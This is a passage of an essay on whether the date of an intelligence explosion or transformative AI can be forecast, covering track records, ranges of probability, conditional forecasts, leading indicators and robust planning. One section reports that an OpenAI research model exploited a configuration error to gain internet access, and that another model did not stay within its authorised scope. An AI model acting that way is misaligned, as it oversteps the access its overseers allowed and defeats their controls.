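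The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgment, which a forecaster can support with a good record. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, with few quantitative models.

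Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who knows it too but never says less than 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take around a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better. If they answered the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000, which is still more than any forecaster answers.

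Their own recommendations also depend on forecasts. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, but also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that they can't be confident of this if the risk is as unpredictable as they claim.

### From extinction to dates

Only some of this applies to timing questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, is more achievable. Many milestones resolve within a few years, so a forecaster can build a track record on them. The problem with very rare events also mostly disappears, because date forecasts often give probabilities between 10% and 90%, where it takes far fewer questions to detect a bias.

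Their points about similar cases and tested theory do apply to the date of an intelligence explosion, because there has never been one and no theory gives the threshold or the returns to research. A good forecasting record on benchmarks is some evidence of skill, but forecasters who did well on the tournament's short-term questions had much the same range of views on distant risks as everyone else.

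Better wording may not solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. They agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy, because the question defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters made the question answerable by replacing what policymakers care about with something easier to check.

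How fully a government must justify a predicted date to the public depends on what it does with the date. If it halted AI development because it expected an intelligence explosion in 2029, it would need to explain why it chose that year. It would have much less to explain if it paid for better measurements of AI progress, because those would be useful whenever the explosion came.

### Replies from forecasters

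Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future all the time, and that those claims are harder to compare when they are stated in words. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would increase the risk, she wants to know by how much.

She also values seeing a probability change as news arrives. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasting works for wars a few months ahead, when troops are visibly gathering. It is weaker evidence that forecasting works for the date of AGI, because nobody knows what the equivalent of gathering troops would be.

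Another of Hickman's examples supports her case, perhaps unintentionally. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original figure. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely".

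Alexander defended such probabilities before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines experts who conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. They might say the same about Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy, although reaching Andromeda would require new physics. "Unlikely" also covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

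He also denies that giving an exact-looking number means claiming to know a lot. As with Raiffa's coin and wrestler, a 50% probability can rest on a lot of evidence or on none. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and in conversation, anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. But a minister who reads "20% by 2030" in a briefing often has nobody to ask.

Alexander's best evidence is the record of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If the team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who acts on 17% will do better in the long run than one who picks another figure. People know this because the team has forecast many political events. There is no comparable record on AI, and Alexander accepts that forecasters should be less confident in those probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him about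 the principle. They still disagree about whether a tentative probability should count for anything when a government has to justify itself.

### Belief, Plausibility and ranges of probability

One response is to report the evidence separately from the odds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, explains how with a six-sided die. A gambler has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn distinguishes three questions she might ask about the next roll:

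- How strongly does the evidence support a star? She knows of one star on six sides, so the answer, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are known to be blank, so the answer, Plausibility, is 4/6.
- How likely is a star? If the hidden sides are like those she has seen, the probability is 1/3.

The probability depends on what she assumes about the hidden sides. If she thought each was equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability would be 5/12. Belief and Plausibility stay the same whatever she assumes, and the gap between them, 3/6, is the share of the die she has not seen.

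A single probability doesn't show how much is unknown, which a policymaker would want to know. By Lohn's method, an expert's 25% chance of extinction by 2100 could mean that the evidence is 25% for it and 75% against, with nothing unknown, or that it is 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown.

When experts disagree, the analyst's choices can change the method's answer about tenfold. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is instead confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a common rule for combining evidence gives 4% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes, and that nobody knows whether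 Belief is more accurate than probability. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against.

Imprecise probability, a simpler tool, uses a range or set of probabilities, such as 10% to 40%, when the evidence doesn't justify a single number. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2006 chat illustrated the idea with market prices. He would buy a bet on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 election at 23 and sell it at 29, but he would buy a bet on someone recovering from cryonic freezing by 2040 at 8 and sell it at 44. The wider gap showed others that he was less sure of the right odds.

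The standard objection is that people can't always decline to trade. A company whose range includes the cut-off for a security measure still has to adopt the measure or go without it. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that ranges can even lead people to refuse free money. Here is a version of his example with two bets on an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028:

Bet A: lose $70 if it happens, win $30 if it does not
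Bet B: win $80 if it happens, lose $20 if it does not

At a probability of 10%, bet A gains $20 on average and bet B loses $10. At 40%, A loses $10 on average and B gains $20. A forecaster whose range is 10% to 40% therefore has no clear reason to accept either bet. If someone offers them one after the other, she may refuse both, even though together they would have paid her $10 whatever happened.

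A defender can answer that she would accept the pair if she considered them together. She can also pick a number from her range when she has to act, without claiming that the evidence singles it out. This is reasonable, but she then concedes that she needs a single number for decisions and keeps the range mainly to tell others what she knows.

She could state a probability and say how far she expects it to move. For example, she might give a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 and expect results on METR's next long tasks to raise it to 40% or lower it to 10%. To be consistent, she must think the lower figure twice as likely, so that the average stays at 20%. Listeners would have odds they could use and would know how much she still expected to learn.

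### Private belief and public claims

Two people with the same beliefs can report different probabilities. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that speakers following "inside view norms" report what their model of the world implies, while those following "Knightian norms" first allow for flaws in the model that they can't identify. Such flaws can be large. For example, someone in 1823 trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 would have compared the sciences they knew and probably never thought of computer science.

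People misunderstand each other when the speaker follows one norm and the listener assumes the other. The speaker says "90%", meaning that she sees few ways to avoid disaster if her model is right. The listener assumes she has already allowed for the chance that her model is wrong, and thinks nobody could be that sure. They then argue about whether anyone can predict the future, and never discuss her reasons. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

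Ngo advises people to make claims about their models where they can, and to say whether a number allows for unknown flaws. For example, an AGI forecaster could say that her model gives a median of 2029, but that she would move it to 2034 in case the model is wrong. Ngo would base the size of this adjustment on how long someone has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. By that standard, anyone predicting when an intelligence explosion will happen should make a large adjustment.

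One commenter doubted that better wording would settle much, because people such as the economist Tyler Cowen disagree with Yudkowsky about how to reason about AI. Ngo agreed that the disagreements were deep, but thought they might matter little once people discussed the details.

Yudkowsky's 2006 position is partly compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's if the norms for using a probability in private can differ from those for citing it in public. An official might privately use a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 to decide what to read and whom to hire, and still refuse to cite it as grounds for a law. But if officials act on a probability they won't publish, outsiders can't check it or learn from its errors.

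### Whether a wider forecast should reassure

In *What To Do*, a reader who accepted that a wide distribution is a good way to say "I don't know" concluded that the less sure people are of the date of human extinction, the safer they should feel. The reader reasoned that the more spread out the probability is, the less of it falls in the near future.

This can be tested with a lognormal distribution, which forecasters often use for waiting times because it excludes negative waits and has a long tail of late dates. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation, σ (sigma), sets how wide the forecast is. If the median is 12 years, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is

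P(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 12) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The table keeps the median at 12 years and widens the forecast.

| σ | 80% interval | Chance within 3 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 to 23 years | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 3 to 43 years | 8% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 2 to 82 years | 18% | 17% |

Widening the forecast raises the probability of an event within three years about sixtyfold. A forecaster who becomes less sure of her model, and so moves from the first row to the last, should worry more about the next three years even though her median has not changed.

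The reader's conclusion holds for a forecast that starts out concentrated on the near term. With a median of two years, the chance of transformative AI within three years falls from 79% to 66% to 61% as σ rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5. In both cases, widening the forecast around a fixed median raises the probability for deadlines before the median and lowers it for later ones, moving both towards 50%.

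The reader may have been thinking of a different kind of spreading. If a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the next 48 years instead of the next 24, the chance of the event within three years halves, from 12.5% to 6.25%, but her median also moves from 12 years to 24. She has become more confident that the event is far off, and she needs evidence for that. The reader seems to have had doubts too, and remarked that a 50% chance before 2040 didn't sound very spread out.

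Safety also depends on more than the date. One commenter on Ngo's post was more pessimistic because AGI's arrival was hard to predict, reasoning that people who couldn't foresee even basic facts about AI would find it harder to make it safe. Another pointed out that doubting a model helps only if what one would believe without it is reassuring.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander describes a cruder form of the same mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He says people did this with AI timelines for years, arguing that nobody could know when advanced AI would come and then behaving as if it would come late.

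His target was Tyler Cowen, whose position is more careful than that. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about the long-term effects of AI. He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that every specific prediction about AI, including human extinction, is unlikely. He supports AI safety work and has funded some of it.

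Cowen's case for going ahead has other premises. He thinks the long period of stability that most Americans have known is ending regardless of what they choose. He expects AI to bring large benefits, doubts that countries would cooperate on a pause, and wants America to lead. Someone could accept all this and still think extinction fairly likely, so Alexander is wrong to present "we should take the plunge" as if it followed from uncertainty alone.

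His criticism is stronger against Cowen's claim that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, so the risk shouldn't impress anyone. Astral Codex Ten compares this to reasoning about a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%. Listing another hundred would halve that estimate. The calculation is worthless because there is no reason to think the items are equally likely.

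Past cases don't settle the matter either. Someone could point out that none of a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity. Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests the opposite. Cowen also relies on a past case when he compares AI to the printing press. If the effects of AI are as unforeseeable as he says, that comparison can't give him much confidence that the benefits will outweigh the harm.

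Forecasters can make Cowen's mistake with dates if they dismiss each year in turn as unlikely and forget that small yearly chances add up.

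## How forecasters can respond when the date cannot be settled

A forecaster who can't name the year of an intelligence explosion can still report something useful in four ways, though each has a weakness. She can give a date that depends on a stated condition, predict a nearer event that there is enough evidence to forecast, publish the full range of her uncertainty, or answer only the part of the question that affects a decision.

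### Stating the conditions

The date of transformative AI depends partly on what companies and governments decide, and in 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training. Axios reported in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

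These decisions affect some forecasts more than others. A two-week pause delays one company by about two weeks, while the published forecasts differ by years. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its deployment, but a forecast of capability would still count the model because it already existed.

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, because it considers this more informative than guessing how much of a slowdown there will be. Readers can then add their own guess. Brendan Halstead gives the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 on that condition. Suppose a reader thinks a serious slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance to 30%. Her overall figure is

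0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails, and this condition may never hold. Read strictly, OpenAI's pauses have already broken it, since the company could have trained faster. The group's November wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", would still hold after a short pause, but people could later disagree about what was substantial. A forecaster can prevent this by defining the exception in advance, for example by saying she will withdraw her forecast only if the leading company stops training new models for more than three months in total.

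Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions for another reason, which is that a planner can't tell from an event's 20% chance whether her own choices would change that chance. They suggest asking how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

That is harder than it sounds, because slowdowns don't happen at random. OpenAI paused because its models had become capable enough to get past its controls. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with these made-up chances:

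| Underlying progress | Chance of a slowdown | Automated coder by 2030 with a slowdown | Automated coder by 2030 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Slow | 10% | 10% | 20% |

A slowdown lowers the chance of an automated coder in both rows. But when the rows are combined, the coder arrives by 2030 in 54% of the cases with a slowdown and only 33% of the cases without one, because most slowdowns happen when progress is fast. The gap between those two figures doesn't measure the effect of a policy, and reading it that way would imply that slowing AI down speeds it up. To advise a government, a forecaster has to hold the underlying pace fixed and estimate what the policy would change.

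Forecasts can also influence the decisions they depend on. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. An early date for AGI might attract investment in the same way, or it might frighten governments into restraint. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing AI development in the United States, and on 30 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee. If legislators adopted the proposals because they believed the group's dates, AI would probably arrive later than those dates. An unconditional forecast would then be wrong because people had believed it, though a conditional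 forecast could still have been right.

### Forecasting a leading indicator

A leading indicator is something measurable now whose movement should come before the event of interest. The AI Futures Project added a new one in August, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. It is coding uplift, the number of times faster that programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1:

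time = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The group's full model has a median required uplift of 32. Estimates of the current uplift vary much more than estimates of the required uplift. In a METR study the current uplift was between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April it averaged 4.

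| Current uplift | Wait if the coder needs 20 | Wait if the coder needs 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 17 months |

Changing the requirement from 20 to 32 moves the date by about four months, while the range of estimates of current uplift moves it by more than two and a half years. This is an improvement on forecasting from time horizons, because most of the uncertainty now concerns something that exists today and that a company could measure, instead of a threshold that no AI has reached. But measurements of uplift are still poor. The AI Futures Project concedes that time horizons are easier to measure, and staff surveys have exaggerated how much AI helps.

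The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue. Uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods. They admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards the views they already held.

A forecaster who uses an indicator should say how much it would change her probability of the event. Suppose she gives an intelligence explosion by 2030 a 25% chance. She thinks a leading laboratory is 80% likely to report a sustained doubling of its research pace by the end of 2027 if the explosion is coming by 2030, and 40% likely if it isn't. Such a report would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3 and raise her probability to 40%. If no laboratory reported a doubling, her probability would fall to 10%. Anyone who disagrees with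 the 80% or the 40% can substitute another figure and recalculate.

The 40% figure is difficult to interpret. Sarma and colleagues include the share of AI research done by AI systems among the indicators to watch, but they point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace of progress. If so, automation would rise almost as fast without an explosion as with one, and the indicator would hardly help forecasters distinguish the two cases.

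Indicators also stop being useful as AI improves. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a test on which AI still performed well below experts. By September, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. Those results were evidence that current methods can go further than many sceptics had thought, but nobody could use them to date an intelligence explosion.

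### Publishing the whole distribution

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval is three to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

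Ord's main argument starts from the disagreement among experts. Someone who gives a narrow range of years must think that her equally well-informed peers are almost never right when they disagree with her. But Ord says that when equals disagree, the other person sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from several fields, and no one person can judge all of their evidence.

Ord adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would summarise it as "you have no idea when it will happen". He concedes that this understates how informative the forecast is, but prefers it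 to "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

A single number would be a poor basis for planning. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in about two cases out of three.

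Disagreement among experts is a good reason to widen a narrow forecast, but it doesn't determine how wide the forecast should be. Experts are partly forecasting different events, are not all equally reliable, and often study the same few graphs. Someone who counts only people at AI laboratories as peers will get a much narrower range than someone who includes economists and superforecasters, and Ord gives no rule for deciding whom to include.

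His definition may also add to the width. The essay gives three examples of the threshold he has in mind: AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter it, but from the valley they can sensibly plan to rope themselves together before they do. He accepts that the concept becomes less useful as people get close, and that this may already be happening with AGI. A precise definition has a drawback too. A forecaster who has to predict when 99% of remote jobs will be automated will put much of her effort into the last and hardest few, which may have little to do with when the world changes.

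A very broad forecast is also hard to test. If transformative AI arrives at any time in the 97 years after 2029, the date will fall inside Ord's interval.

Readers can do more with a distribution if the forecaster also publishes which assumptions strongly affect it. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A reader who knows this can concentrate on that assumption. METR's simpler alternative has eight parameters, so it is easier to understand, though it might leave out something important.

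Publishing the drivers of a forecast also helps explain later revisions, which would otherwise look like indecision. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with research before that point. The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 Eli Lifland had moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

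Halstead's model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He published both sets of figures, so readers can see how much he allowed for flaws in the model.

More data may not narrow the distribution. The AI Futures Project expects results from 2026 to reduce, on average, its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive, but warns that this uncertainty "could easily go up" if the results lead it to forecast a later date.

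### Asking only what the decision needs

Most plans don't require knowing the year transformative AI will arrive. Ord, for example, considered writing another book, which he expected to take about five years to have a real impact. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five, so the book's expected value was still roughly 80% of what it would otherwise have been.

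He could have decided with a much vaguer forecast. If the chance is anywhere between 5% and 40%, the book keeps between 60% and 95% of its value. Suppose it would be worth twice as much as his next-best project, which pays off at once. It is then still worth between 1.2 and 1.9 times as much, so he should write it whichever figure is right. (This assumes that a book that comes out too late is worth nothing.)

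For many governments, the useful question is whether the chance of transformative AI within five years is negligible. Ord's estimate of 20% clearly isn't. The most sceptical figure is the superforecasters' 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, or about 8% if their bias on AI tests applies here too. A government would need to be very confident in the 1% figure to ignore a precaution worth taking at 5%. If the precaution were worth taking only above 15%, the informed forecasts would fall on both sides of that threshold, and the government would have no clear answer.

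The weakness of this approach is that "negligible" depends on costs and losses that people also dispute. Sarma and colleagues warn that almost any safety spending looks justified when compared with a large enough catastrophe. Precautions also have downsides that are easy to overlook. Rules can favour big companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss.

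Some decisions need something close to a date. A ministry that can afford only one large retraining programme has to choose when to start it, and it can't choose between 2028 and 2035 just by knowing that the chance of transformative AI within five years is not negligible.

### Eight questions as of December 2026

The table shows whether questions about AI timing meet the four conditions for being answerable: fixed wording, evidence that distinguishes between the possible answers, a trustworthy method and a narrow enough range.

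| Question | Wording | Evidence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index be at the end of 2027? | Fixed, unless Epoch AI revises the index | Strong | Trend extrapolation, with a short record | Answerable to within several points |
| Will a leading laboratory report a sustained doubling of its research pace by the end of 2027? | Needs a baseline and a minimum duration | Fairly strong | New, with few measurements | Answerable once someone fixes the wording |
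| Will a leading company pause its main training for a month or more in 2027? | Needs a definition of "main training" | Weak: a few short pauses in 2026 | Judgment | A wide range |
| Is the chance of transformative AI within five years negligible? | Needs a cut-off | Enough for low cut-offs | Comparison of many forecasts | Answerable for cheap precautions |
| In which year will an automated coder arrive? | Mostly fixed | Moderate | Models without a record | A range of several years |
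| In which year will an intelligence explosion start? | No agreed marker for the start | Weak | None with a record | Unanswerable with present evidence |
| How long will it last? | Needs a chosen end point | Very weak | None with a record | Unanswerable with present evidence |
| Will one ever happen? | No deadline | Weak | General arguments | A matter of judgment, and "yes" can never be refuted |

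The capability index is the easiest to forecast because it has risen steadily and the deadline is close. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 161, rising by 15 points a year, and at that rate it would reach about 182 at the end of 2027. In September Epoch AI measured GPT-6 Astra at 167, which raises the projection to about 187 at the same rate. A single model release can therefore put a forecast off by five points, or a third of a year's progress.

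METR has already estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in research at Anthropic, so a reported doubling of the research pace would not be very surprising. Whether a company reports one depends heavily on what counts as the normal pace, and on whether a company that reaches double speed chooses to publish that.

The automated coder has a clear definition, but it depends on whether a company would rather lose its programmers or its AI. No company will actually face that choice, because it can keep both, so somebody has to judge which it would choose. That judgment could easily date the coder's arrival a year too early or too late, which matters if the question asks for a year. Halstead's forecast also leaves a 20% chance that the coder arrives after January 2035.

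Better data from AI laboratories would make it easier to estimate the year an automated coder arrives, and eventually perhaps how long an intelligence explosion would last.

### Two mistakes and a hedge

Ord warns planners against choosing whichever date they like from the credible range. He compares a planner who does this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The experts' uncertainty is a reason to prepare, even though the volcano probably won't erupt.

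He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away. For transformative AI, it probably won't until the events are very close, and a government that waits that long is in effect choosing to have only the crudest responses left.

Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risks may hedge too much. He worries that some of them have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

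If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will have changed by then. Other companies may lead the field after a financial crash, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. People who warned of an earlier date may have lost credibility. Ord therefore advises against tailoring every plan to today's politicians and companies, and against making predictions that would discredit the people who made them if nothing happened for years.

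A late arrival also leaves time for projects that grow slowly, such as training students, building organisations or founding a field of research. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord guesses that if a person's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after she considers them.

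Someone could accept Ord's whole distribution and still work mainly on early arrival, because the same effort may achieve more there. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, work aimed at it must be more than four times as effective as work aimed at later dates to have a higher expected value. Preparation for an early date may also remain useful if AI comes late, while a research field that matures in 2036 can't help in 2029. Ord agrees that work done now is more valuable because it is neglected, and says that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Whether the advantage is large enough will vary by project.

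### Triggers for reassessment

Planners can also decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues call such evidence a "reassessment trigger" and suggest two that would undermine plans based on a late date. One is an AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Claude had reached 26% on Anthropic's own index by August 2026, so the 50% mark may not be far away, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. A government that relied on this trigger would want an outside evaluator to confirm the number. It would also have to check often, because nearly all of the rise to 26% happened within six months and an annual review could have missed it.

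Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Good thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. Sarma and colleagues therefore want indicators to structure a continuing assessment without committing anyone to a particular response.

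However, a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. One compromise is to fix the procedure but not the outcome. For example, a law could require an agency to publish a revised plan within 60 days of an independent finding that AI does half of the research at any leading laboratory. The agency could still conclude that nothing needs to change, but it would have to give its reasons.

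Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. They would fund research and training continuously, regardless of forecasts. Help for displaced workers can start once job losses are measurable, but governments have to build the systems to deliver it years earlier.

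### Choosing a plan that works for several dates

Robust decision-making is a method for choosing among plans when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert and others developed it at RAND, where researchers have used it to help a southern California water agency plan for a climate it couldn't predict. Analysts start with the plans, test each one by computer against many possible futures, and find the conditions in which it fails. They then look for a plan that does acceptably in most of those futures, rather than the usual approach of looking for the best plan for the most likely one. They often include ways to change the plan later.

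An example with two possible futures shows the idea. Suppose a government can spend its budget on emergency measures that are ready within a year, on a long-term programme of research and training, or half on each. The numbers are invented scores for how much good each plan does. The last column shows the most that each plan could fall short of the best plan for whichever future occurs.

| Plan | Transformative AI within five years | Transformative AI later | Largest shortfall |
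|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Long-term programme | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Half of each | 40 | 62 | 20 |

Splitting the budget is close to the best plan in either future, though never the best. At a 10% chance of early arrival, the split scores 59.8 on average and the long-term programme scores 63. At 40%, the split scores 53.2 and the long-term programme scores 42. Officials whose estimates range from 10% to 40% can therefore agree to split the budget, and they will lose little if the lower figure is right.

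The result depends on the bottom row's assumption that half the money achieves well over half the good. That is reasonable if the government funds the best projects first, but some projects are useless when half finished. If the split plan scored 25 for early arrival and 35 for later arrival, its largest shortfall would be 35, still the smallest in the table. A planner who looked only at the largest shortfall would therefore choose it, even though no probability of early arrival would make it the best plan on average. At 50%, for instance, it would score 30, while either of the others would score 35.

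A government can sometimes do better than a split by starting the long-term programme and switching to emergency measures if a warning sign appears. Suppose that, when arrival is early, the warning comes in time in half of cases. If the plan scores 50 in those cases and 0 in the rest, it averages 25 for early arrival. With no false alarms, it still scores the full 70 for later arrival. It then beats the original split if the chance of early arrival is below about 35%. Planners should prepare more in advance when they expect less warning.

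Robust decision-making still requires judgment about probabilities, because someone has to choose which futures to test. Including a very unlikely one, such as an alien invasion, would distort the advice. Sarma and colleagues recommend spending on expertise, on testing AI systems and on international forums because these help whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. They admit that under the shortest timelines much of this would not be ready in time.

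### Whether the date should dominate

Yudkowsky told Baez in 2011 that timescales should not dominate the choice of what to work on, and that people should compare causes by how much is at stake and how much difference one more person would make. He distrusted intuition about both, citing a survey in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and only $88 to save 200,000. He thought millions of people already worked on the environment and practically nobody worked on safe AI, where the whole future was at stake.

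*Timescales Matter*, the reply on LessWrong, came from someone choosing between doing technical research on AI and training more people to think clearly about such problems. Long-term outreach was probably pointless if AGI was likely within a couple of decades, and working on AGI was probably pointless if it was unlikely within the century. One option seemed far better than the other, but which one depended on when AGI would arrive, and the writer found that uncertainty "almost physically painful".

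Both positions are reasonable because they concern different choices. The date matters little to someone choosing a problem that will need solving whenever AI comes, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing between a method that takes five years and one that takes thirty. Even Yudkowsky's choice depended somewhat on the date, because he could have left the problem to later generations if he had expected AI in a thousand years.

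Commenters on the post disagreed about what to do next. One thought that people's estimates differed because each had put different "garbage" into the calculation, and advised the author to stop trying to improve the guess and get used to deciding without it. Another compared the problem to a strategy game in which a player builds capacity before racing for the finish, and found it annoyingly unclear, with a median of 2030, whether the race had started. A third warned that if missing insights delay AGI for a long time, computers will be much faster by the time somebody finds them, so the first AGI will be more powerful from the start.

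The author tried a web tool for estimating when transformative AI will arrive and found that it didn't help much, because too many of its inputs were as uncertain as the answer. The most practical suggestion was to divide the work with someone trustworthy, so that one person does research on AI and the other does outreach. How to divide it depends on how quickly the benefit of each additional hour of research help falls. If an hour a week from the second person gives the research 80% of the benefit of their full-time help, they should spend the rest of the week on outreach.
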